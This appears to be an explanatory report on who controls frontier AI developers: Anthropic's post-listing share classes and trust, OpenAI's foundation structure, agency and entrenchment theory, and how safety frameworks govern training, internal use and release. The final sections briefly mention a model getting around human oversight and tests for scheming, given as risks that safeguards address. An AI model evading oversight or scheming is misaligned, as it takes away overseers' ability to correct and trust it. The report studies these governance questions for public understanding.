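Three groups used to elect Anthropic's directors. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), common shareholders elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president; investors holding voting preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi; and the trust elected the other four. In September 2026, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a structure that would give its seven co-founders voting control of most corporate matters, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The new share classes came with the stock market listing in November.

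| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public shareholders; each co-founder also owns about 240 million | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | One share, held by a company the co-founders own | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
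| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

The general vote now elects all three directors the trust does not, so investors no longer choose one director on their own. Issuing more Class A stock does not dilute the founders' percentage, and neither does a sale by Amazon or Google, whose Class N shares generally convert to Class A when an unrelated buyer acquires them.

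The founders' Class F share has no expiry date. Lichtenberg reports that a co-founder can give away 98 percent of their stock and still have a say in how the share votes. All seven have pledged to give away 80 percent. The share disappears only after the founders' company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days.

### The trust behind the majority

The trust has five seats, and trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Four seats were filled in late October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. The others are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined that month. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds support his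 view, since they have long experience running or advising institutions and none of them became known for studying how AI systems fail.

Anthropic's trustees cannot stop a release. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the company's filing gives them no authority over day-to-day management or setting strategy. They can give advice and choose directors. Because management's reports go to the directors, the trustees probably learn most of what they know about a model from the people they are supposed to hold to account.

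The trust had the right to elect a majority of the board, but by early October 2026 it had filled only three of its four seats. Its directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. As long as the fourth seat was empty, they were not a majority. If Razavi had sided with the Amodeis, the vote would have been three against three, and Dario Amodei would have decided it, because the charter in force at the time let the chief executive break ties.

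### Three disputes at Anthropic

Suppose Dario Amodei wants to release a model and the trustees think it is dangerous. They would have to persuade the directors they elected to forbid the release or dismiss him. If those directors refused, the trustees could remove them and elect others. If all four of the trust's seats were filled and all four directors agreed, they would win the board vote four to three.

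The trust's first difficulty is getting four directors, because the board's nominating committee must consent to one of them. Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That status exempts it from the requirement that independent directors oversee nominations, so the founders could have a say on the committee. If the committee withheld consent to a replacement, the trust would be back to three directors.

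The founders could also seek the staff's support. The cover page of Anthropic's filing mentions only "certain limited matters" for Class E shares, and Popular AI describes these as specified protections. The founders could not overrule the trust alone, so if Mowshowitz is right that they could do it with the employees' votes, the employees would decide the outcome. Unlike OpenAI's staff in 2023, they would only have to vote, without threatening to leave or needing somewhere to go.

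So the trust wins if it can fill its seats and the staff support it or stay out of the dispute. If most of the staff back the founders, the founders win, and this time the charter would favor the chief executive.

A split among the founders would help the trust. Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah jointly hold the Class F share, and a majority of those who remain decides how to vote it. The Amodeis therefore need two of the other five for a majority. If four of those five turned against the Amodeis, they could use the share to vote them off the board, though dismissing Dario Amodei as chief executive would still take a majority of the directors.

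When the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F share's votes are divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes. If Class A splits 60 to 40, the founders' 50.1 percent splits the same way, and the overall result is 60 to 40, as if the share did not exist. With seven founders and a yes-or-no question, they can fail to reach a majority only if someone abstains. Failure becomes much more likely when an even number of founders remain.

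Even then, the buyers in the offering would not necessarily decide. Anthropic (2026) announced an offering of 980 million Class A shares when it set the price, while the seven founders own about 1.7 billion between them. Lichtenberg describes the share as following the public's votes. If the count of those votes includes the founders' own Class A shares, the deadlocked founders would still have more votes than all the buyers combined.

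At the other extreme, a few founders could keep control for a long time. The founders' share survives as long as three of them stay in the founders' company, and two of three are a majority, so two people could eventually control 50.1 percent of the general vote. Once the founders' share is gone, Class A holders will control the general vote and its three seats. The trust's share never expires, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

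Public shareholders who opposed both the founders and the trust would lose. Anthropic tells them in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a shareholder vote. All the Class A holders together would have 49.9 percent of the vote, less the founders' own holdings, and the trust's seats never come up for a general vote. Public shareholders could sue if they owned enough stock, or they could sell it. Selling would hurt employees, whose pay depends on the share price, but Anthropic would not need more money from investors for some time, because Zinner reports that it expects to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it.

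### What each body has done so far

| Body | Who chooses its members | What it learns | Strongest power | Use so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation's board | The board itself | Most of what the company's board learns, through shared directors | Replace the company's directors | An earlier board dismissed Altman in 2023, and he returned within a week |
| Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board | Through its chair, what the company's board learns | Halt a release | The 2025 documents mention no case |
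| Attorneys general | Voters | Notices of major changes; in California, regular meetings too | Object to a restructuring, or sue | Obtained the 2025 conditions |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees | Probably what directors and managers tell it | Elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's board | Has elected directors, but not in an open conflict with the founders |
| Anthropic founders' company | The seven co-founders | Its members include the chief executive and the president | Cast 50.1 percent of the general vote | Has had the share only since November 2026 |

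Of the outsiders on this list, only the attorneys general have made either company change its plans. They could also rely on a court and a statute, and OpenAI's staff could not make them back down by threatening to resign.

### Doubts about the trust

Early critics of Anthropic's trust said that nobody outside could tell whether it had any power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, on terms that Anthropic had not published. A later post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, criticized the trust for being slow to use the rights it did have. The trust had not replaced two trustees who left, one in December and one in April, and it had left a board seat unfilled.

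The trust has since filled most of its seats, which weakens the charge of idleness, although one board seat and one trustee position were still vacant in October 2026. The complaint about secrecy stands, because the trust agreement was still not public when loops described the company's structure that month. The old charter gave shareholders no way to override the trust without its consent, so loops concluded that any such mechanism must be in the agreement. Anthropic could settle much of this argument by publishing the agreement. Those entitled to enforce it include the company itself and stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, none of whom would gain much from a trust that cost them money.

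Anthropic defends the trust by arguing that its trustees can be independent because they have nothing to gain financially. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company says it wanted directors to have the right incentives at "key junctures" with consequences far beyond Anthropic. On this view, a trust that rarely does anything visible may be working as intended. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a longer legal account from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, presents the trust as a refinement of the public benefit corporation because it adds trustees who can choose directors with the mission in mind. This addresses a real weakness of ordinary public benefit corporations, whose directors owe their seats to shareholders. How much it helps depends on whether the trust can prevail in a disagreement with the people running the company, which early critics doubted.

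### Guardians who make things worse

Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter have the opposite worry, that such bodies may do too much, which they call the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors refused to renew the license of the company's Israeli partner. Unilever lost more than $20 billion in market value over the following months, and several American states sold pension fund holdings in it. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the partner permanent rights. It later spun off its ice cream business.

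Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023, where directors who distrusted Altman lost their seats and Altman ended up in charge. He argues that the new structure constrains the Foundation's directors no more than the old one did. He thinks they probably won't "do anything crazy" but their successors might. He also told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board. That overstates Altman's role in choosing the board that replaced the old one, since D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him, stayed on.

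The comparison with Ben & Jerry's is limited because the OpenAI Foundation has more to lose from a bad decision. Ben & Jerry's directors could damage a parent company in which their brand was a small part, and they bore little of the cost. The Foundation has a large stake in the business it supervises, and would lose tens of billions of dollars if a reckless decision cut the company's value by a third. That should make it careful, but it may also make it slow to stop a profitable release.

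Fried preferred Anthropic's arrangement because a supermajority of investors could end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. He thought the trustees would back off if investors strongly objected, so they could influence the company only within limits. The forum critics had read the same provision as proof that the trust was powerless. They disagree about whether a rash decision by a few unelected trustees is worse than an unsafe release, since the override guards against the first but could keep the trustees from stopping the second.

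Fried was speaking in June 2026, before Anthropic published its new share classes. If the investors' right survived the listing and counts votes in the ordinary way, the investors would now need the founders' votes to use it. On Mowshowitz's reading, the trustees have to worry about the founders and employees instead of the investors. This check differs from the one Fried praised, because the founders run the company the trust is supposed to oversee.

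### Amoral drift

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 student note in the *Harvard Law Review*, doubts that structures like these can withstand the pressure for profit over time. The term "amoral drift" comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it in 2017 to describe how a company can come to act against its shareholders' moral preferences. Suppose a company keeps a profitable but harmful product off the market, and a bidder who plans to sell the product offers shareholders a premium. Each small shareholder knows that her own decision will almost never determine whether the bid succeeds, so she takes the premium. The bid succeeds and the product goes on sale, even though most shareholders would have voted against selling it.

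Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is open to that kind of bid today. A buyer could acquire every share that OpenAI's investors own without gaining the right to appoint a director, and at Anthropic the buyer would face both the founders' 50.1 percent and the trust. The note focuses more on the people whose money and skills the companies cannot do without, and OpenAI's history supports that emphasis. In negotiations over money, the Foundation lost its right to cut off Microsoft, without any takeover or shareholder revolt. Fried similarly observes that nobody chose OpenAI's structure as the best one available; it was what remained after each round of fundraising.

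The main evidence against steady drift is that two attorneys general reversed part of it at OpenAI in 2025. Anthropic has no charity above it, so no attorney general has that kind of standing there. Its trust would have to rely on the employees. If the trustees hold back a valuable model and the founders call a vote to overrule them, the voters will own shares that the delay has made less valuable.

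## When does a chief executive become impossible to remove?

A board can normally dismiss its chief executive at a single meeting, and shareholders can vote out directors who refuse to act. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and Elon Musk at SpaceX, which now owns xAI, are protected from both because each controls the votes that choose the directors. Sam Altman lacks that control at OpenAI, but when the board dismissed him in 2023, the staff threatened to leave and he soon returned. Economists treat protection through voting control and through staff support as part of an older problem, that the people who run large companies mostly spend other people's money.

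### The cost of hiring someone to decide

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define an agency relationship as a contract in which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service that involves delegating some decisions. If both look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. The agency cost has three parts. Monitoring cost is what the principal spends to restrain the agent through audits, budgets, pay schemes and operating rules. Bonding cost is what the agent spends to guarantee his own good behavior. Residual loss is what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from those that would be best for her.

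Suppose a chief executive owns 5 percent of his company and can make a deal worth $10 million to him that costs the company $100 million. It might be an acquisition that makes him famous, or a contract with a relative's firm. His shares lose $5 million, so he comes out $5 million ahead, while the other shareholders lose $95 million. He would reject the deal if he owned more than 10 percent. In general, he goes ahead when his private gain is larger than s × L, where s is his share of the stock and L is the company's loss.

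Now suppose the other shareholders spend $4 million on auditors, the chief executive spends $1 million on producing detailed accounts, and the chance of the bad choice falls from certainty to one in five. The shareholders' expected loss is then $19 million, and the agency cost is 4 + 1 + 19 = $24 million, compared with $95 million with no checks. More audits that cut the chance to one in ten would save another $9.5 million, so if they cost $12 million, the shareholders would do better to accept the remaining risk of misconduct.

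Investors who expect a founder to misbehave offer less for the shares, so he bears the expected cost of his misbehavior when he sells. After the sale he is still tempted to misbehave, and doing so can't lower the price he already received.

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, asked how companies survive when their managers bear so little of the cost of mistakes. They argued that companies do so by splitting the four steps of a decision between two groups: managers propose it and carry it out, while a board ratifies it and checks the result. One person can safely do all four only if he owns nearly the whole business, because then he bears the losses from his own mistakes.

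A founder who is chief executive, chairs the board and controls the election of its members controls all four steps of the decision process without owning nearly all of the business. On Fama and Jensen's account, such a company should struggle against better-governed rivals. Zuckerberg has held that position at Meta since it was listed in 2012, and the company earned $60 billion in 2025. Profits alone don't show whether his judgment was worth more than the check on him would have been, or whether Meta's hold on advertising was strong enough to cover the cost of his mistakes.

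### Entrenchment by law

Supervoting shares, which usually carry ten votes each, are the most reliable way to make a founder impossible to remove. If a founder holds all the ten-vote shares and everyone else holds one-vote shares, he has a majority of the votes once he owns more than one eleventh of the stock, about 9.1 percent.

| Holder | Company | Share of votes | Share of stock | Private gain that would outweigh a $100 million loss to the company |
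| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX, including xAI | 82.4% | About 46%, or 40% without an award he has yet to earn | About $46 million |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 60.8% | 13.5% | $13.5 million |
| Larry Page and Sergey Brin together | Alphabet, which owns Google | 52.7% | At most about 11% | At most about $11 million |

The Meta figures are as of April 1 and come from the company's proxy statement (Meta, 2026). Musk's figures are projections for just after SpaceX's stock market listing and come from the company's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on June 3. The estimate of Page and Brin's stake comes from a shareholder proposal reproduced in *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, published by PRI, an investor network.

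By the measure in the last column, Musk has the most reason of the four to care what his decisions cost SpaceX's other shareholders. He is also the hardest to remove. SpaceX's charter allows only the holders of its ten-vote Class B shares to remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, and he holds 93.6 percent of that class. Class B holders also elect 51 percent of the directors as long as any Class B shares are outstanding. All shareholders together elect the other directors, and he has most of those votes too.

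SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and it has used recent Texas law to make it harder for shareholders to object. According to *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter from the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, a shareholder must own 3 percent of the company to sue directors on its behalf. Counted by number of shares, that is about $53 billion worth at the expected offering price of $135, compared with $2 million for a suit over the mission of a listed Delaware public benefit corporation. To put a proposal to a vote, a shareholder must hold 3 percent for six months and solicit holders of 67 percent of the votes. Everyone except Musk holds under 18 percent combined, so no one can meet that requirement without soliciting him.

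Alphabet's two founders could together replace its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, through the board. Neither has a voting majority alone, so if they disagreed, the remaining shareholders would decide.

Shareholders without control can still vote, and their votes show what they would do if they had control. In 2026 a proposal against Meta's dual-class shares failed with 26.5 percent of the vote, according to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. If Zuckerberg cast all his votes against it, at least two thirds of the other votes were in favor, and more if some shareholders did not vote. A proposal at Alphabet for one vote per share also failed, with about 31 percent. If Page and Brin cast all their votes against it, more than 70 percent of the other votes were in favor.

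### Do protected managers do worse?

The best-known attempt to measure entrenchment is *What Matters in Corporate Governance?* by Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2009). Earlier research had scored companies on 24 provisions that weaken shareholders, and had found that companies with many of them were worth less. Bebchuk and his co-authors suspected that most of the 24 did nothing. They picked six and gave each company a point for every one it had:

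- a staggered board, in which only about a third of the directors stand for election each year, so a challenger has to win two annual elections to get a majority
- limits on shareholders' power to amend the bylaws
- a requirement for more than a simple majority to approve a merger
- a similar requirement for changing the charter
- a poison pill, which lets a board dilute a hostile bidder's stake by issuing cheap shares to everyone else
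- golden parachutes, large payments to executives who lose their jobs in a takeover

Companies with higher scores on the 0-to-6 scale tended to have a lower Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by what its assets would cost to replace. From 1990 to 2003, an investor who bought the companies scoring 0 and bet against those scoring 5 or 6 would have earned about 7 percent a year more than the risk of those positions explained. The other 18 provisions had no such association with value or returns. The study found suggestive evidence that the six provisions lowered company value, but struggling companies also have more reason to adopt defenses.

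The finding on stock returns has held up badly. Johnson, Moorman and Sorescu (2009), in *A Reexamination of Corporate Governance and Equity Prices*, found that well-protected and poorly protected companies cluster in different industries, and that the extra returns vanished once they adjusted for industry. Bebchuk, Cohen and Wang (2013), in *Learning and the Disappearing Association between Governance and Returns*, agreed that the pattern ended around 2000. They argued that investors had learned to price bad governance, which would explain why the returns disappeared while the lower valuations remained.

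The underlying data were also poor. *Cleaning Corporate Governance* (Frankenreiter, Hwang, Nili and Talley, 2021) compared the original 24-provision index with companies' charters and found errors in more than 80 percent of the scores. Correcting them substantially weakened the link between governance and returns. Bebchuk and his co-authors had taken their six provisions from the same source.

*Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (Cremers, Litov and Sepe, 2017) presents a challenge that bears more directly on AI companies. It followed companies that adopted or dropped staggered boards and found no loss of value on average. Value tended to rise after adoption among companies that did a lot of research or depended on close relationships with customers and suppliers. The paper's explanation is that a board with some protection can credibly commit to long projects.

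None of this measures founder control, because the index leaves out companies with more than one class of voting stock. For those, Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Among technology companies that have listed since 1980, those with several share classes beat similar stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed similar stocks by 2.4 points. Part of the gap is probably selection, since founders can insist on extra votes when investors are eager for their shares. Three years is also too short to test the main worry, which is about long-term value. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018) found that dual-class companies start out with higher valuations than similar single-class ones and lose the advantage six to nine years after listing. That finding supports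 the Council of Institutional Investors, which told SpaceX that such structures damage shareholder value "over the longer term".

### Entrenchment by indispensability

*Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) describes a manager who needs no legal protection to keep his job because he favors investments that are worth more under him than under anyone else, even if a different investment would be better for shareholders.

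For example, suppose one project is worth $100 million under the current manager and $95 million under the best replacement, while another is worth $90 million under him and only $50 million under a replacement. Shareholders should prefer the first. But if he chooses it, they gain by replacing him as soon as his pay and perks cost them over $5 million more than a replacement's would. If he chooses the second, he can take up to $40 million more than a replacement before shareholders, who can vote him out at any time, would gain by doing so. He therefore chooses the second, and shareholders can end up with $50 million instead of $95 million.

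Altman was hard to replace, as this model predicts, but its explanation of why fits him less well. In November 2023 he had one of six votes on the board and, by his own testimony, no shares in OpenAI. But the directors could not replace his relationships with staff, investors and Microsoft. Nothing in the testimony suggests that he built these relationships to protect his position. Raising money and recruiting people are part of a chief executive's job at a young company, and they make him harder to replace whether or not he intends it.

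Unlike Musk's, this kind of protection is not written into a charter, so directors can misjudge it badly, as OpenAI's did. It also weakens over time. OpenAI has more than ten times as many employees as it did in 2023, so a rival would find it much harder to promise them all jobs. The company now buys computing power from several suppliers and has more executives whom staff and investors know. Altman may therefore be easier to replace, but the board could find out for certain only by dismissing him, and a board that remembers the last attempt will want a very strong reason.

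Altman also lacks the incentive that Jensen and Meckling rely on. He owns no shares, so s is zero, and under the formula he would accept any private gain, however large the company's loss. His reputation and his hopes for OpenAI do restrain him, perhaps more than a few percent of the stock would, but a board cannot adjust either of them.

### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

The founders of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, wanted legal protection for the laboratory as a whole. Hodson (2019), in *DeepMind and Google*, reported that before the sale they had obtained an agreement under which an ethics board would control any artificial general intelligence the company built. They then spent years negotiating for more. According to Olson (2021), in *Google Unit DeepMind Tried—and Failed—to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, they proposed a legal structure like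 those used by nonprofit groups, arguing that a single company should not control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks, and DeepMind's managers told staff in the spring of 2021. A panel made up mostly of senior Google executives was given ethical oversight of DeepMind's work.

DeepMind's founders were in a weak bargaining position with Google. Google owned the whole company, so they had no shareholder votes to withhold. They also depended on Google's money. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and that year Alphabet wrote off about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. If DeepMind had become independent, Google would have had to keep funding research it no longer controlled. The founders could have resigned, and many researchers might have gone with them, but hardly any other company could then have offered the same computing power.

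Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, gained leverage after ChatGPT appeared, because Google was anxious to catch up with OpenAI. He might have got further with his demand for independence if he had made it in 2023. Instead, in April of that year, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, and put him in charge of both. He probably has more say over Google's AI now than an independent DeepMind would have given him, but Pichai and the board can take it away.

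### Is founder control worth having?

*Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (Goshen and Hamdani, 2016) defends founders who insist on keeping control. A founder may see value in a strategy before investors do, and if they can dismiss him, they will do so after the first bad year. Control lets him carry the strategy through. If it succeeds, all shareholders benefit in proportion to their holdings, so he can want control without wanting to exploit them. Investors accept some agency cost in exchange for a chance to profit from his vision.

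In October 2022, with Meta's share price down by more than half that year, the investor Brad Gerstner published a letter asking Zuckerberg to cut staff costs by 20 percent, trim capital spending by at least $5 billion a year and limit spending on the "metaverse", his virtual worlds project, to $5 billion a year. Two weeks later Zuckerberg laid off 11,000 people, but he did not accept the limit on metaverse spending, and Meta's virtual reality division lost more than $70 billion from 2021 to 2025. A board that answered to shareholders would probably have stopped much of that spending. It might also have stopped some of the data center spending that Meta later needed for AI, because both looked extravagant in 2022.

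Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017), in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, accept that founder control may be worthwhile when a company lists, but object to control with no end date. They argue that the founder's insight becomes less special as the market changes and he ages, and that he can sell shares while keeping his votes. They point to Sumner Redstone, who at 92 still held about 80 percent of the votes at the media companies Viacom and CBS while people around him fought in court over whether he was mentally competent.

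The personal benefits of control also explain why founders will not give it up voluntarily, even when doing so would make the company more valuable. Suppose that moving Meta to one vote per share would raise its value by $10 billion, and that control is worth $2 billion to Zuckerberg in influence and satisfaction. His 13.5 percent stake would earn him only $1.35 billion of the gain, so he would refuse. If he owned less stock, he would gain even less from the change and have more reason to refuse.

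The Council of Institutional Investors wants extra votes to expire after seven years unless the other shareholders extend them, a provision called a sunset. Under that rule, Google's founders would have needed an extension in 2011 and Zuckerberg in 2019. SpaceX has no sunset. Its Class B shares lose their extra votes when Musk sells them, but he can pass them to family members and certain trusts with the votes intact, so they could keep control after his death. Fortune (2026) reported that state financial officers and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, objected to the plan based on press reports before the filing came out, and that the filing contained every provision they had opposed.

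People who want founders to protect a safety mission from shareholders are using Goshen and Hamdani's argument for a purpose they did not intend. Their founder pursues a strategy he believes will earn more than the market, whereas a founder who holds back a profitable model for the public's sake is asking investors to accept less. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* describes the company's long-standing claim that its mission requires insulation from investors, and the share structure that came with Anthropic's listing gives the founders a majority of the general vote. That protects the mission for as long as the founders remain committed to it. Bebchuk and Kastiel's point that a founder's vision can become outdated applies equally to a founder's scruples, which can weaken over time. A sunset on the founders' voting control would not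 help, because it would transfer control to shareholders who never promised to protect the mission.

### Loyal to the wrong people

In agency theory, a good manager does what the shareholders would want. That standard is not enough for a company that might cause harm on a very large scale.

Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion. Releasing its new model would add $15 billion to its value but carry a 1 percent chance of an accident that does $5 trillion of damage. Such an accident would bankrupt the company, but its shareholders would lose only their $1 trillion, because the law does not make them pay a company's debts. Their expected loss is therefore $10 billion, which leaves them an expected gain of $5 billion, so a chief executive perfectly loyal to them would release the model. Even if victims recovered the entire $1 trillion, they would bear the other $4 trillion of damage, an expected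 cost of $40 billion that he does not count. Overall, the release is expected to cost society $35 billion more than it brings in, before counting what customers gain beyond the price they pay. If that gain exceeds $35 billion, the release is good for society, but he would go ahead either way.

Shareholders are also members of the public, which softens this a little. A pension fund that owns a slice of every large company would lose money on its other holdings if one developer caused a disaster, so it has more reason to be careful than someone whose fortune is in that developer alone. The votes show little sign of such care. At Meta's 2026 meeting, a proposal for a report on how the company oversees the data it uses for AI got 10.2 percent. On a normal turnout, that is about 30 percent of the votes Zuckerberg does not control, less than half the support for ending his control. The proposal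 was about privacy and copyright, so the vote is at best a rough guide to how shareholders would vote on a dangerous model. Anthropic does at least warn investors, as Lichtenberg notes, by mentioning "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its own filing.

Jensen and Meckling offer a partial answer. They call it seriously misleading to ask whether a firm has a social responsibility, because a firm is a legal fiction that connects contracts among people who want different things. The people an accident would injure have no contract with the developer, so in this framework the law has to protect them by limiting which contracts are allowed and making companies pay for damage. But a company can't pay more than it is worth, which is the gap in the example.

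A chief executive whom shareholders cannot remove is free to refuse the release. His small stake makes him a worse agent for them, but it also means he loses less money by refusing. Giving up the $5 billion would cost Musk about $2.3 billion at his share of SpaceX, Zuckerberg $675 million, and Dario Amodei, who owns about 2 percent of Anthropic, $100 million. A chief executive with no protection would lose his part of the money and perhaps his job. Because his stake is small, an entrenched founder who badly wants to be first would also lose just as little by releasing a model that is bad for shareholders and everyone else.

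## Who must approve a training run or a release?

Even a chief executive whom shareholders cannot remove has written procedures to follow. For dangerous models, the main ones are in the company's safety framework. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and most other frontier developers published theirs after a 2024 summit in Seoul.

Suppose OpenAI plans a model called Heron and expects it to be very good at hacking. The latest published version of OpenAI's main policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from April 15, 2025 and covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It aims to prevent "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated May 2026, which is meant to satisfy Californian and European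 law. Its threshold for harm is lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

### Chips and training

Heron first needs chips, and neither document has a procedure for allocating them. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, can recommend long-term investment in safeguards, and the chief executive or his delegate must provide the resources. But nobody has to show the group how many chips Heron will get or which projects will lose them. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, took effect on July 8. Its main parts cover recommendations to the industry, safety goals, risk reports and governance, and none is about dividing up computing power.

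This gap affects safety monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If Heron's training and testing included $500 million of monitored activity, monitoring it would cost about another $100 million. If the original budget left that out, safety staff would have to ask for chips already promised to another team.

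At OpenAI, a training run needs no special approval just because it is large. The Preparedness Framework mostly covers deployment, though OpenAI will test a model during development if it forecasts a severe risk. The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear.

OpenAI rates a model High for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets. It rates a model Critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. A High model needs stronger security during development. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

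OpenAI writes that standard itself. In April 2025 it had not yet done so, but expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On August 7, 2026, it decided that a model called Astra might have reached Critical, and on August 18 it was still promising the update. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, confirmed the rating and called the new safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released Astra two days later. It had delayed parts of the training while it built the safeguards, but it both set the standard and judged whether it had met it.

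Staff have one written instruction to stop an activity. Under OpenAI's August rules, a likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A pause could interrupt part of Heron's training, but the rule gives these teams no say over whether to start the training.

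### Anthropic's promise to pause

Before February 2026, Anthropic would have had a stricter rule for a model like Heron. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, describes the original commitment, which was to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Later versions allowed some exceptions. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, if Anthropic could not immediately provide the protections a model required, it would act promptly to reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" until it could.

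Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. It separately recommends what the whole industry should do, and an appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors.

The familiar argument for the change is that a careful developer should not fall behind less careful rivals. But every developer can make this argument, and a promise to pause is most likely to be needed when developers are competing. A fixed promise also helps employees. Someone who saw Heron training without the required protections could have pointed to a breach of the policy, but now they might have to argue that their bosses had used poor judgment.

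In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, according to its public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). On November 30, it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Dario Amodei announced the pause in an essay. When a company pauses by choice, the people who chose the pause can also end it without breaking a promise.

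### Using the model in-house

OpenAI's staff could start using Heron before the company had made any decision about releasing it. If Heron is rated High for cybersecurity, the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against the model's own misbehavior before "large-scale internal deployment", which it does not define. For a High rating in biology, the listed safeguards against misuse apply only before external deployment. For a High rating in speeding up AI research, the framework lists only security controls, although such a model would be most useful inside the company.

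The Safety Advisory Group reviews significant agents that OpenAI uses only internally if they substantially advance what its models can do. Less important systems can go unreviewed. The Frontier Governance Framework applies to internal use only "in some cases", and then only to the risk that a model gets around human oversight. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, lists alignment tests and close monitoring among the safeguards for internal deployment. These safeguards could catch a problem with Heron, but they do not specify who must approve its use.

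The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the company's review before internal deployment. Outside safety tests may come too late for this stage. In *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a survey of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, one company said that outside safety tests had finished only after broad internal deployment. Another said it had completed the outside tests for situational awareness, scheming and cyberattacks beforehand, but not all the others.

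### Testing and release

Before Heron's release, OpenAI's staff would run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can find that Heron has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper work, such as tests by outside experts. If it has crossed a threshold, a second report describes the safeguards and the risk that would remain. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or proposes other conditions. It tries to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

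The group's findings matter because the framework requires no new safeguards for a model that crosses no threshold. But OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs.

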